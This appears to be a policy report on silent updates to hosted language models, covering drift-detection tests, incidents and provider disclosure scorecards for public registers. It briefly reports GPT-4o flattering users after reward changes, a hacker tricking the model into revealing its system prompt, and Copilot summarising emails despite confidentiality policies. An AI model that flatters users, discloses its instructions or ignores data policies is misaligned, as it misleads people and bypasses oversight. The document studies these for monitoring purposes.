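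No host has confirmed any of the 37 changes. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one change looks harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the returned words changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably from a superficial change to the software that turns tokens into text.

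### The chance of a change between annual reviews

Across all hosts, the 37 changes occurred in 42.8 endpoint-years, a rate of 0.86 a year. If changes were random and independent, the chance of at least one between two annual reviews of a register would be

$$1 - e^{-0.86} \approx 0.58$$

or 58%. With a review every four months, the chance of a change between one review and the next would be 25%.

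The rate varied greatly between hosts. The last column below applies the same formula to each rate:

| Host | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Chance of a change within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 89% |
| Azure | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 73% |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 59% |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 55% |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 33% |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

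A public body should not apply the 58% figure to its own service, and even the figure for its own host may be unreliable. Azure had only two changes, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.5 a year. OpenAI's rate could be as high as 0.4 a year, which would mean about a one-in-three chance of a change between annual reviews. The ten hosts did not include AWS or Anthropic, so the study provides no estimate for GOV.UK Chat.

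The changes were not independent either. One model on Nebius changed three times between August and October 2025. Clustered changes affect fewer endpoints, so the formula overestimates the chance that a typical endpoint changes. The strict counting rule lowers the estimate, because it ignores every change with an *S* below 1.

### Testing without log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many hosts, but only 164 of them (23%) returned log probabilities. For the others, a monitor has to work from the text of the answers.

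In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared whole passages. They asked each endpoint to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, about ten times each, and measured how closely the continuations matched, position by position. If an endpoint's passages resemble each other more than they resemble passages from a reference model, the endpoint is probably serving something other than that model. In simulations, the test typically caught an altered model 77.4% of the time.

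"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1, and 11 endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them was about as far from Meta's model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Azure's and Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, is a co-founder of Together AI.

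An endpoint that differs from the published weights may have differed from the start. To detect a change over time, a monitor can run the same test on the endpoint's earlier and current answers. A closed model like Claude has no published weights to compare against, so a monitor would have to do something similar.

Passages are expensive to collect every hour, and this test reached an AUC of only 0.670 on the altered models described above. That comparison is a little unfair, because the group that invented log-probability tracking designed those alterations to be small. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, describes a more sensitive test that also needs only text. The test sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, to zero. With most prompts, the model then starts its answer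 with the same token every time. But for a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. The model alternates between them, and a tiny change in the weights can break the tie.

The monitor sends each of five border inputs 50 times to establish a baseline, and three times at every later check. If two replies to an input are still equally likely, all three replies will match one time in four. This would happen for all five inputs in only about one check in a thousand, so such a result is strong evidence of a change. On a larger set of altered models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year.

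In a field test, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512`. The change was announced, but customers who missed the notice were using a different model under the old name. Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier study's 0.86. The two studies used different endpoints and counting rules, which is another reason not to treat 0.86 as typical.

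The search found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. It failed for two models on AWS's Bedrock service because the host hid their reasoning, including the first token. On Azure, Microsoft has listed log probabilities and the temperature setting as unsupported for reasoning models, which rules out both cheap methods as designed.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test that asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they tend to choose. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored sample from an endpoint that the tester trusts. It reliably distinguished 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A check cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models the researchers priced.

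Miao and colleagues' test is meant to catch resellers that secretly substitute cheaper models, but it also reacts to other changes. When they gave GPT-6 Sol a persona in the system prompt, every test raised an alarm even though the model was the same. For several models, even minor changes to settings often raised alarms. A monitor who tests a department's chatbot this way could easily mistake an edited system prompt for a new model.

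Lightweight identity checks also raise false alarms and miss substitutions. *One Token Is Enough* (Brückner, 2026) identified 165 models from one-token answers. With about 120 queries per check, the rates of both errors were 10.6%. A weekly check of an unchanged model would therefore raise five or six false alarms a year.

### Drift within one named version

Tests that tell models apart tend to average out small variations, but these matter when a provider adjusts the system around a model and keeps the model's name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis study this kind of drift using `system_fingerprint`, a code that OpenAI returns with some replies. OpenAI says the code identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign of change.

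Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The alias `gpt-4.1` returned 223 different fingerprints. Even the most stable name, the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, returned 37, and the most common of these appeared in only 18.8% of replies. However, the alias `gpt-4o` shared most of its fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, as one would expect if requests for the alias went to that snapshot.

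The fingerprint is therefore not a stable identifier. But Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints and did not compare answers, so their results do not show that the model's behaviour drifted. The August 2024 snapshot had 129 fingerprints in those two months, yet Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in its log probabilities between June and December 2025. The periods do not overlap, so both findings may be right. I think many fingerprints mark differences between servers that barely affect the output. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

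### Unexplained alarms and missed changes

An alarm does not identify the cause of a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors endpoints by sending 800 very short requests every few hours. In December 2025 it flagged a change at a host called Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. This is one of the few cases in which a host has confirmed an outsider's alarm.

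Some endpoints are so unstable that it makes little sense to speak of a change. In November 2025, nearly every check of the open-weight model Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none.

A large statistical change may also have little practical effect. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming tasks, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The log probabilities that follow the letter "x" are even less related to how a model answers a question about childcare. New hardware could set off an alarm without noticeably changing the answers citizens receive. Conversely, an edit to a system prompt could make a chatbot refuse tax questions without any change to the underlying model.

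Monitors can miss changes too. If a host shortened its answers at busy times, the first token might stay the same, so a monitor that checked only that token would miss the change. Leshin and colleagues' system detected a new model version at the next check, but when they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, it took 18 checks to detect the change.

A host could also hide a change by recognising the letter "x" and returning stored numbers. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk more damage to the host's reputation than an undisclosed update would. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest adding private test prompts that change over time. Technical limits can also prevent the check. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter. This made the one-token check impossible there, though OpenAI did not add the requirement to its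 own API.

### The access that a monitor needs

An outsider can run most of these checks with an ordinary customer account, but has to know which host, region and snapshot to test. For GOV.UK Chat in 2025, this would have meant sending requests to AWS in Ireland using the identifier in the register. These checks might detect changes made by AWS or Anthropic, but not the government's edits to its own system prompt. The provider's contract may also be an obstacle, since Abraham and Bucknall found terms that could restrict independent testing at six of nine providers.

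Testing the chatbot itself is harder because users of the app receive a finished answer without log probabilities and cannot set the temperature. An outsider could compare whole answers using Gao and colleagues' test, but any difference it detected might come from an edit to a GOV.UK page rather than a change to the model.

The Government Digital Service could do better because it controls the rest of the system. Its engineers could send one fixed prompt to the bare model, and another with the chatbot's system prompt and a saved set of GOV.UK pages. If both results shifted, the host or provider would be the likely cause. If only the second shifted, the engineers could check their own recent edits first. They could also give outside researchers a test account with these settings, without publishing the system prompt.

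Hosts could make much of this investigation unnecessary. Replicate, one of the hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps old versions available. Anyone who saved the hash with their test results can later check whether the deployment has changed. For closed models, Ristea and Mavroudis propose secure hardware that signs each answer and certifies the configuration that produced it. This could expose even deliberately hidden changes, but the provider would have to cooperate, and the necessary infrastructure does not yet exist for AI at commercial scale.

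In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin makes the more modest request that hosts disclose every change and return log probabilities, at least for open-weight and older models, where there is less risk of the probabilities being used to copy the model. Chauvin's group is still monitoring many endpoints and is preparing a website with live results. Readers of a register could look up a public service's model there if the register named the host and the exact snapshot.

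## What past incidents show about how changes are noticed

Hosts have confirmed very few of the changes that outside monitors detected, so cases in which a company later explained what had gone wrong are a more useful guide to how changes are noticed. In most of the six cases below, users complained before the company's own tests showed a problem. Readers of an accurate register record would not have learned that anything was wrong in any of the six.

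### An update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that, according to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

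The change was in the model layer. OpenAI had trained the model further with several adjustments, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks before release. It generally did well on standard test sets and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users in the trial liked it.

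None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI almost certainly knew of the risk. Its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged flattery, and its staff had been discussing the problem for some time.

OpenAI did not announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. At least one outsider tried to work out what caused the model's flattery. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the updated model into revealing its system prompt, then compared it with the prompt after the rollback. He found differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI attributes the flattery to training and mentions a prompt edit only as a remedy, so Pliny may have mistaken part of the fix for the cause.

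### Edited instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI published the statement the next day.

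Whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process, so no test had a chance to catch it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems missed. It had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources in February.

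xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every edit. A dated public log of prompt changes is exactly what an outsider needs for that part of a system's history. However, it did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code caused Grok to take in a set of old instructions. xAI noticed bad responses the next morning, and the update had been live for 16 hours when the company switched the chatbot off.

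The old instructions arrived through other code, so someone who checked only the published prompt could easily have missed them. A public body that published its system prompt would also need to confirm that the model receives no other instructions.

### Faults around an unchanged model

Both Grok failures were hard to miss, but a smaller drop in quality can last for weeks, especially if it affects only some requests. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, describes two bugs of this kind. The first degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers between 5 August and 4 September 2025, and its effect grew from 29 August. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the affected models. The company published most of these details on 9 September, after fixing both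 bugs, and thanked users for the detailed reports that helped to isolate them.

GOV.UK Chat's record, published a month later, lists Sonnet 4 as the chatbot's language model. But the chatbot uses the model through AWS, and Anthropic's status entry lists only the company's own services as affected. A reader could not tell from both pages whether the chatbot had given worse answers that August.

The 2026 case is better documented. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to three separate changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the tool sometimes appeared to freeze while the model was thinking. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.

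On 26 March, Anthropic made a change that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the tool delete it again at every later turn, so Claude no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It removed the instruction four days later, when a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

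Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problem. The memory bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. The instruction about length had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of testing.

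A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", Fortune (2026) reported, and other users complained that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. Anthropic had, however, explained at least the first change in a message inside the tool.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API. A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in late March would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that the complaints were imaginary. This is a good reason for public services to test the finished chatbot as well as the model behind it.

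### A habit that grew from release to release

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI wrote in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that these increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

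The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response without it. In training, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers in training.

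OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward in mid-March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had also picked up the habit of mentioning goblins. So OpenAI instructed Codex, its programming tool, not to mention them unless they were clearly relevant. Outsiders found this instruction and joked about it before OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

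Unlike most bugs, this one did not show up as a falling test score. A set of 500 questions about taxes and benefits would probably have missed it too, since a word as rare as "goblin" might not appear in any of the answers. Overusing that word does little harm, but a chatbot could pick up a habit of sounding too certain about tax rules in the same way. Testers who save the full text of every answer can at least go back and count a suspicious phrase after somebody notices it.

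### Confidential email in Copilot

The case closest to a public service concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search and summarise a worker's emails. Organisations can label an email confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from using it. In early 2026 Copilot used labelled emails in the drafts and sent items folders despite these policies. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) dates the first customer reports to 21 January and Microsoft's notice to administrators to 3 February.

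A log seen by The Stack shows that Microsoft identified a "code issue" and began to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the fault on 3 February. The patch still had not reached every customer on 19 February. The first notice mentioned only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", and the press took two weeks to report the fault.

TahawulTech reported that the notice also appeared on a support dashboard for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England. The NHS told the BBC that the contents of the emails had stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed. Concern about patient information was reasonable because NHS England's guidance acknowledges that the emails available to Copilot may be about patients.

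This may not have been drift. Microsoft has not made clear whether an update broke the policy in January or the policy had never worked for those folders. Office 365 IT Pros considered email in the sent folder easy to test before release, and that seems right. An organisation could run that test itself by labelling an invented email as confidential and regularly asking Copilot about it.

### How long the changes lasted

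The delays in this table run from the day a change went live. Copilot's run from the first reports because the start date is unknown, so its true delays may be longer.

| Case | Layer | Change live | First noticed | Public admission | Repair | Days to admission | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Model | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April, by users and OpenAI | By 29 April | 29 April | 5 or fewer | 5 |
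| Grok's edited prompt | System | 14 May 2025 | 14 May, by users | 15 May | No date given | 1 | Unknown |
| Bugs in serving Claude | System | 5 August 2025 | By early September, by users | 9 September | 5 September | 35 | 31 |
| Goblins | Model | November 2025 | November, by users and a researcher | 29 April 2026 | Partial, from mid-March | At least 150 | About 120, in part |
| Copilot and confidential email | System | By 21 January 2026 | 21 January, by customers | 3 February, to customers only | Unfinished on 19 February | At least 13 | More than 29 |
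| Claude Code | System | 4 March 2026 | Early March, by users | 23 April | 20 April | 50 | 47 |

The conspicuous failures ended fastest. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's outbursts appeared in ordinary conversations, and people could share them publicly within minutes. Failures lasted longer when they affected a minority of requests, appeared when people used the product in a particular way, or looked like a harmless habit.

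These durations can be used to estimate how often someone would need to test a service. If a fault starts at a random time, the chance that a scheduled test falls within it is roughly the fault's length divided by the time between tests. A test every four months would have had a 4% chance of falling within the five days of the GPT-4o update and a 39% chance for Claude Code's 47 days. A weekly test would have had a 71% chance for GPT-4o and would certainly have run during the Claude Code problems, but it would have detected either fault only if its questions exposed it.

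### What a register would have shown

If a British department had run a public chatbot with each of these faults and kept its record accurate, the version field would have stayed the same in nearly every case. OpenAI changed GPT-4o without renaming it, and Sonnet 4 kept its name while the bugs degraded its answers. The British form has no field for a prompt like Grok's or a reasoning setting like Claude Code's. An official might have described them under the system's architecture or maintenance, but nothing in the guidance would have prompted a correction on the day they changed.

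The increase in mentions of goblins is a partial exception. If a department had moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and promptly updated its record, readers could have compared the date of the move with when goblins became more common, though the record would not have shown the increase itself.

Copilot might have had no public register entry, because summarising one's own email resembles the meeting summaries that British policy exempts. NHS England asks organisations in its guidance to update their internal registers of information assets when they adopt Copilot, but the public cannot consult these registers.

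The Dutch form would have revealed even less because it has no version field. The French duty covers tools like these only if they are the basis for decisions about individuals. After the repair, a public body would have had no dedicated place on any of the forms to report what had happened.

### Incident databases

A public incident database can fill part of this gap. The OECD runs one that groups news articles about the same event and classifies the harm. Its entry for the Copilot fault, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), has a short summary, links to press coverage and a searchable category of harm, none of which a register provides.

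The entry dates from 18 February, four weeks after the first customer reports and 15 days after Microsoft's notice. A database that depends on the press cannot give warning before the press does. It is more useful for checking later whether a product has had similar problems before.

An AI system wrote the summary, so readers should treat it with some care. It describes "unauthorized access to private emails" and classifies the event as a direct harm. Microsoft told The Stack that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. In both accounts, Copilot processed emails it should not have, but someone who read only the entry would probably imagine something more serious.

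The entry would be difficult to link to a register because it does not give a software version or the date of any change, and does not mention the NHS. It lists the affected groups as "business" and "workers" and the industries as digital security and IT hosting, so someone searching for incidents in health care or government would be unlikely to find it.

A shared system identifier, such as Das and Guha recommend for registers, would not link news stories about a fault to the register entries for the affected systems. It would identify one council's chatbot, but a provider's fault can affect hundreds of chatbots at once, and the news stories will not list them. Matching the stories to register entries would require the product or model, the host and the dates. At present, a reader can only search a register for a brand name and guess which of the results were affected.

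### Changes that never become case reports

In all of these cases, somebody noticed the change and the company then chose to explain it. These cases therefore provide little evidence about changes that went unnoticed or unexplained.

Looking only at reported incidents also makes internal testing look worse than it is, because when a test stops a bad update before release, there is no incident to report. The cases show that tests can miss serious problems, but not that they usually do. The table also leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, so the typical delay is probably longer than these six cases suggest.

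The products are also unusual in how many people use them or how often. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and programmers may use Claude Code all day. These programmers remember how it behaved last week and have colleagues with whom they can compare experiences. Someone who asks GOV.UK Chat how to register for tax has no earlier answer to compare and may never use it again.

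Whether anyone notices a fault also depends on how many people it affects. GOV.UK Chat received just over 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before its official launch. A fault in 0.25% of the answers would have affected about 38 of them, or five or six a week. Most of the people who received those answers could not have recognised them as faulty, and few would have complained.

A bug in OpenAI's Codex in 2025 affected at most that share of sessions. It sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which users could hardly overlook. OpenAI found the cause while investigating wider complaints that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team sorted through more than 100 reports a day, removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse and confirmed that quality fell when the tool repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space.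 The team found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline.

Some of the apparent decline may have come from users, who were connecting Codex to more tools than before. OpenAI's tests suggested that simpler set-ups worked better. As with the January tax rush, this part of the decline would reflect a change in users' demands rather than in the system.

Many complaints never get an investigation like this. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, a GPT-5.6 user described small changes from about 19 August, then a slow decline and a sudden "cliff". The change may have been real, but neither the user nor readers can tell without earlier test results or a dated account from OpenAI.

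A company can also lower quality on purpose and try to hide it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to give subtly worse answers to people who appeared to be developing frontier language models. Anthropic wrote on page 13 of the model's system card, a document about its abilities and safety, that the lower quality would "not be visible to the user". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the immediate outcry among researchers, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's retreat a day after the release. The critics had read about the policy in the system card. If Anthropic had left that sentence out, they would have had to infer the policy from bad answers, which look much like a model's ordinary mistakes.

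## What model providers disclose about updates

Public bodies, like the critics of Claude Fable 5, depend on companies' disclosures, because an official can enter in a register only what the provider or host has told its customers. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how much nine providers and seven hosts disclose about versions and changes. The providers averaged 44.4%, and none of them lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one the provider tested for safety.

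### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The scorecard has 29 questions for providers, such as whether a company keeps a changelog and how much notice it gives before retiring a model. Four more questions apply only to hosts. One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and logged more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so it is unclear how closely two raters would agree.

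OpenAI scored the most points, 23 out of 37 (62.2%). Cohere, a Canadian provider, scored 22 points but has a slightly higher percentage because two questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it. Anthropic scored 54.1%, Google 48.6% and Meta, the lowest, 21.6%.

These totals are a poor guide to what a public body would learn. Questions with a numerical answer are worth up to three points, so notice periods and model lifetimes can together earn nine, almost a quarter of the maximum. Naming the exact snapshot that went through the safety tests earns one. The individual answers are more useful:

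| What the provider discloses | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety test results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| How to choose a snapshot that will not change | 5 of 9 |
| Changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Changes that affect safety, such as new filters | 2 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
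| The exact snapshot used in the safety tests | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to match a served answer to the tests of that exact system | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's own chatbot | 0 of 7 |

For changes in behaviour, the paper's text gives four providers, but the code beside it gives three. On either count, most providers announce new models and prices more reliably than they announce changes to models already in use. A register that copied everything these companies publish would therefore have good launch dates but a poor record of later changes.

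As the last row shows, Anthropic does not disclose which snapshot runs Claude at any given time, so knowing that GOV.UK Chat uses the same model as Claude does not help readers identify which snapshot it runs.

The zeros are probably the most reliable results, because Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and the appendices of safety reports for counterexamples. However, they looked only at public information. A government could negotiate a contract that requires more disclosure, but readers of its register would benefit only if the contract let the government publish what it learned.

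### From a safety test to a served answer

Suppose a department builds a chatbot on GPT-5 and wants to use OpenAI's own safety results as a baseline. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI published safety scores for several variants in each category of harmful content, under names such as `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The department's engineers would request a dated snapshot such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but OpenAI does not state in the card which snapshot produced which scores.

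A matching model name would not be enough either. When the API returns a model name with an answer, the customer has to trust OpenAI that the name is accurate. No public information shows that the weights, system prompt and safety classifiers behind the answer are the ones OpenAI tested. If the chatbot did worse than the system card suggested, the department could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model since testing it or had tested a different one.

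OpenAI's usage policy covers the whole service, so nobody can tell which revision applied to the model in the tests. All nine providers write their policies this way.

Anthropic comes closest to linking its published test results to the model it released. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot. However, some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores cannot serve as a baseline for the released model.

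Six of the nine companies publish comparisons between one version and the next, and xAI corrected an error in its earlier reporting, so the limits of their disclosures aren't evidence that they neglect safety testing. A department could learn a lot from the disclosures about how a family of models tends to behave, but it couldn't show that a particular result applied to its own service.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that could supply part of the missing link. The provider first commits to one model, and can then attach to each answer a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. If the safety testers had received proofs tied to the same commitment, a department could check that its chatbot ran on the model they tested.

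Computing overhead rules out proving every answer in a public chatbot. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Proving one answer in a thousand would add only about 7% to 10% to the computing bill. Such spot checks would be worthwhile if the host could not predict which answers it would have to prove, but they would not detect a department's own edits to its web pages.

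### One alias, ten releases

DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` has been available since May 2024. When the company released DeepSeek V2.5, it moved both `deepseek-chat` and another alias, `deepseek-coder`, to the new model. It kept the old names so that customers' software would keep working. This is convenient for a small council with no engineers to spare, because its chatbot gets a newer model without any code changes.

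An entry in the council's register naming `deepseek-chat` would have stayed literally correct through all ten releases, but a reader who compared test results from before and after them would have been comparing different models under the same name.

DeepSeek documents these releases, so a reader who knows that the name is an alias can look up roughly which model it referred to on a given date. Groq, which hosts models, also has a written policy of sending requests for older Llama models to newer ones. If a company publishes no such history, a tester who recorded only the alias cannot work out afterwards which model gave the answers.

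### The same model from different hosts

Governments often buy models through a cloud host, as the Government Digital Service does for GOV.UK Chat, so the provider's documentation may not describe what they get. Retirement dates are the easiest difference to see. AWS kept all three of these models running for months after their providers had withdrawn them:

| Model | Retired by its provider | Retired by AWS | Difference |
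|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Command R (March 2024 version) | 15 September 2025 | 19 August 2026 | 338 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 143 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 121 days |

The extra months help a department that needs time to test a replacement. But an outsider can't rerun old tests on the provider's API, because the model is no longer available there.

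Filters matter more for behaviour. Azure applies its own content filter to GPT-5 by default, so a department that buys the model there may see more refusals than OpenAI's published results suggest. Those extra refusals would reflect a difference between hosts rather than drift.

Numerical precision, which a host may reduce to save money, is harder to check. Together AI publishes the format in which it stores each model's weights, such as the four-bit MXFP4 format it uses for OpenAI's open-weight model `gpt-oss-120b`. Groq, which serves the same model, and the other five hosts don't disclose the precision they use. If one of them switched to a lower-precision format, the model's name would stay the same, and an outside monitor might flag a change that nobody could explain.

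Abraham and Bucknall conclude from Together AI's example that the other hosts could publish this information and choose not to. Their conclusion is convincing for open-weight models. The provider of a closed model would have a somewhat better reason to keep the format private, because it might give competitors a clue about running costs.

The hosts' scores don't show these differences. Six of the seven hosts got three points out of four, and Fireworks AI got two. Only Together AI passed the question about precision, so AWS, Azure and Google must have passed all the others, including one about fixed identifiers for deployments. Replicate also got three points, although the paper describes its identifiers as stronger than any other host's. An official choosing a host would learn more from the individual answers than from the score.

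### What a content hash covers

Replicate's identifiers are stronger than dated names like `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Each is a hash of the deployment's files, so changing even one weight produces a different identifier. A dated name isn't computed from the files, so customers have to trust the company not to reuse it for a changed model.

Suppose a tester runs 500 questions on a Replicate deployment in March and saves the hash. If the answers are worse in June but the hash is the same, the packaged files have not changed and the tester should look for another cause. If the hash is different, the tester can still call the March version and run both versions on the same day. This is a much cleaner comparison than comparing June's answers with saved answers from March, because the questions, grader and date are all the same.

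A hash covers only what the host puts into the package. If a department sends its system prompt and retrieved web pages with each request, it can change either without affecting the hash. The temperature setting and the hardware that runs the model can also change without affecting it. For a service like GOV.UK Chat, an unchanged hash would rule out one important cause of drift, a change to the package, but not these others.

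A different hash also doesn't show how much has changed. Fixing a typo in one packaged file would alter the hash as completely as replacing the model would. Customers still have to trust that the host is running the files it hashed, which is the problem FlashProve is meant to solve.

A provider of closed models could publish a hash of each snapshot without revealing the weights, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. Trade secrecy is therefore a weak argument against publishing hashes.

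### Terms that discourage testing

When companies disclose too little, outsiders can test the models themselves, but the terms of service may restrict this. Cohere prohibits using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their models to develop competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Together AI is the only one of the hosts to publish its numerical formats, but it bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

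Cohere has the highest percentage for disclosure, but it also has the most explicit ban on checking what it discloses. The three providers whose terms passed, Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, all scored below 41% overall.

Abraham and Bucknall count both kinds of clause as restrictions, which makes the situation look a little worse for public bodies than it is. A department that tests its own chatbot is not building a rival to Claude or GPT-5, so a clause about competing products should rarely affect it, although Cohere's clause could. University researchers who also train models have more to worry about, and a cautious lawyer might tell them not to publish.

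In the paper's one example of enforcement, Anthropic cut off a direct competitor, OpenAI, from the Claude API in July 2025 under a clause about competing products. Press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns. The paper gives no case of a provider cutting off an academic or a watchdog, but it recommends a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Protection might require them to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. Even without such a law, departments can ask for permission to test and publish when they negotiate a contract.

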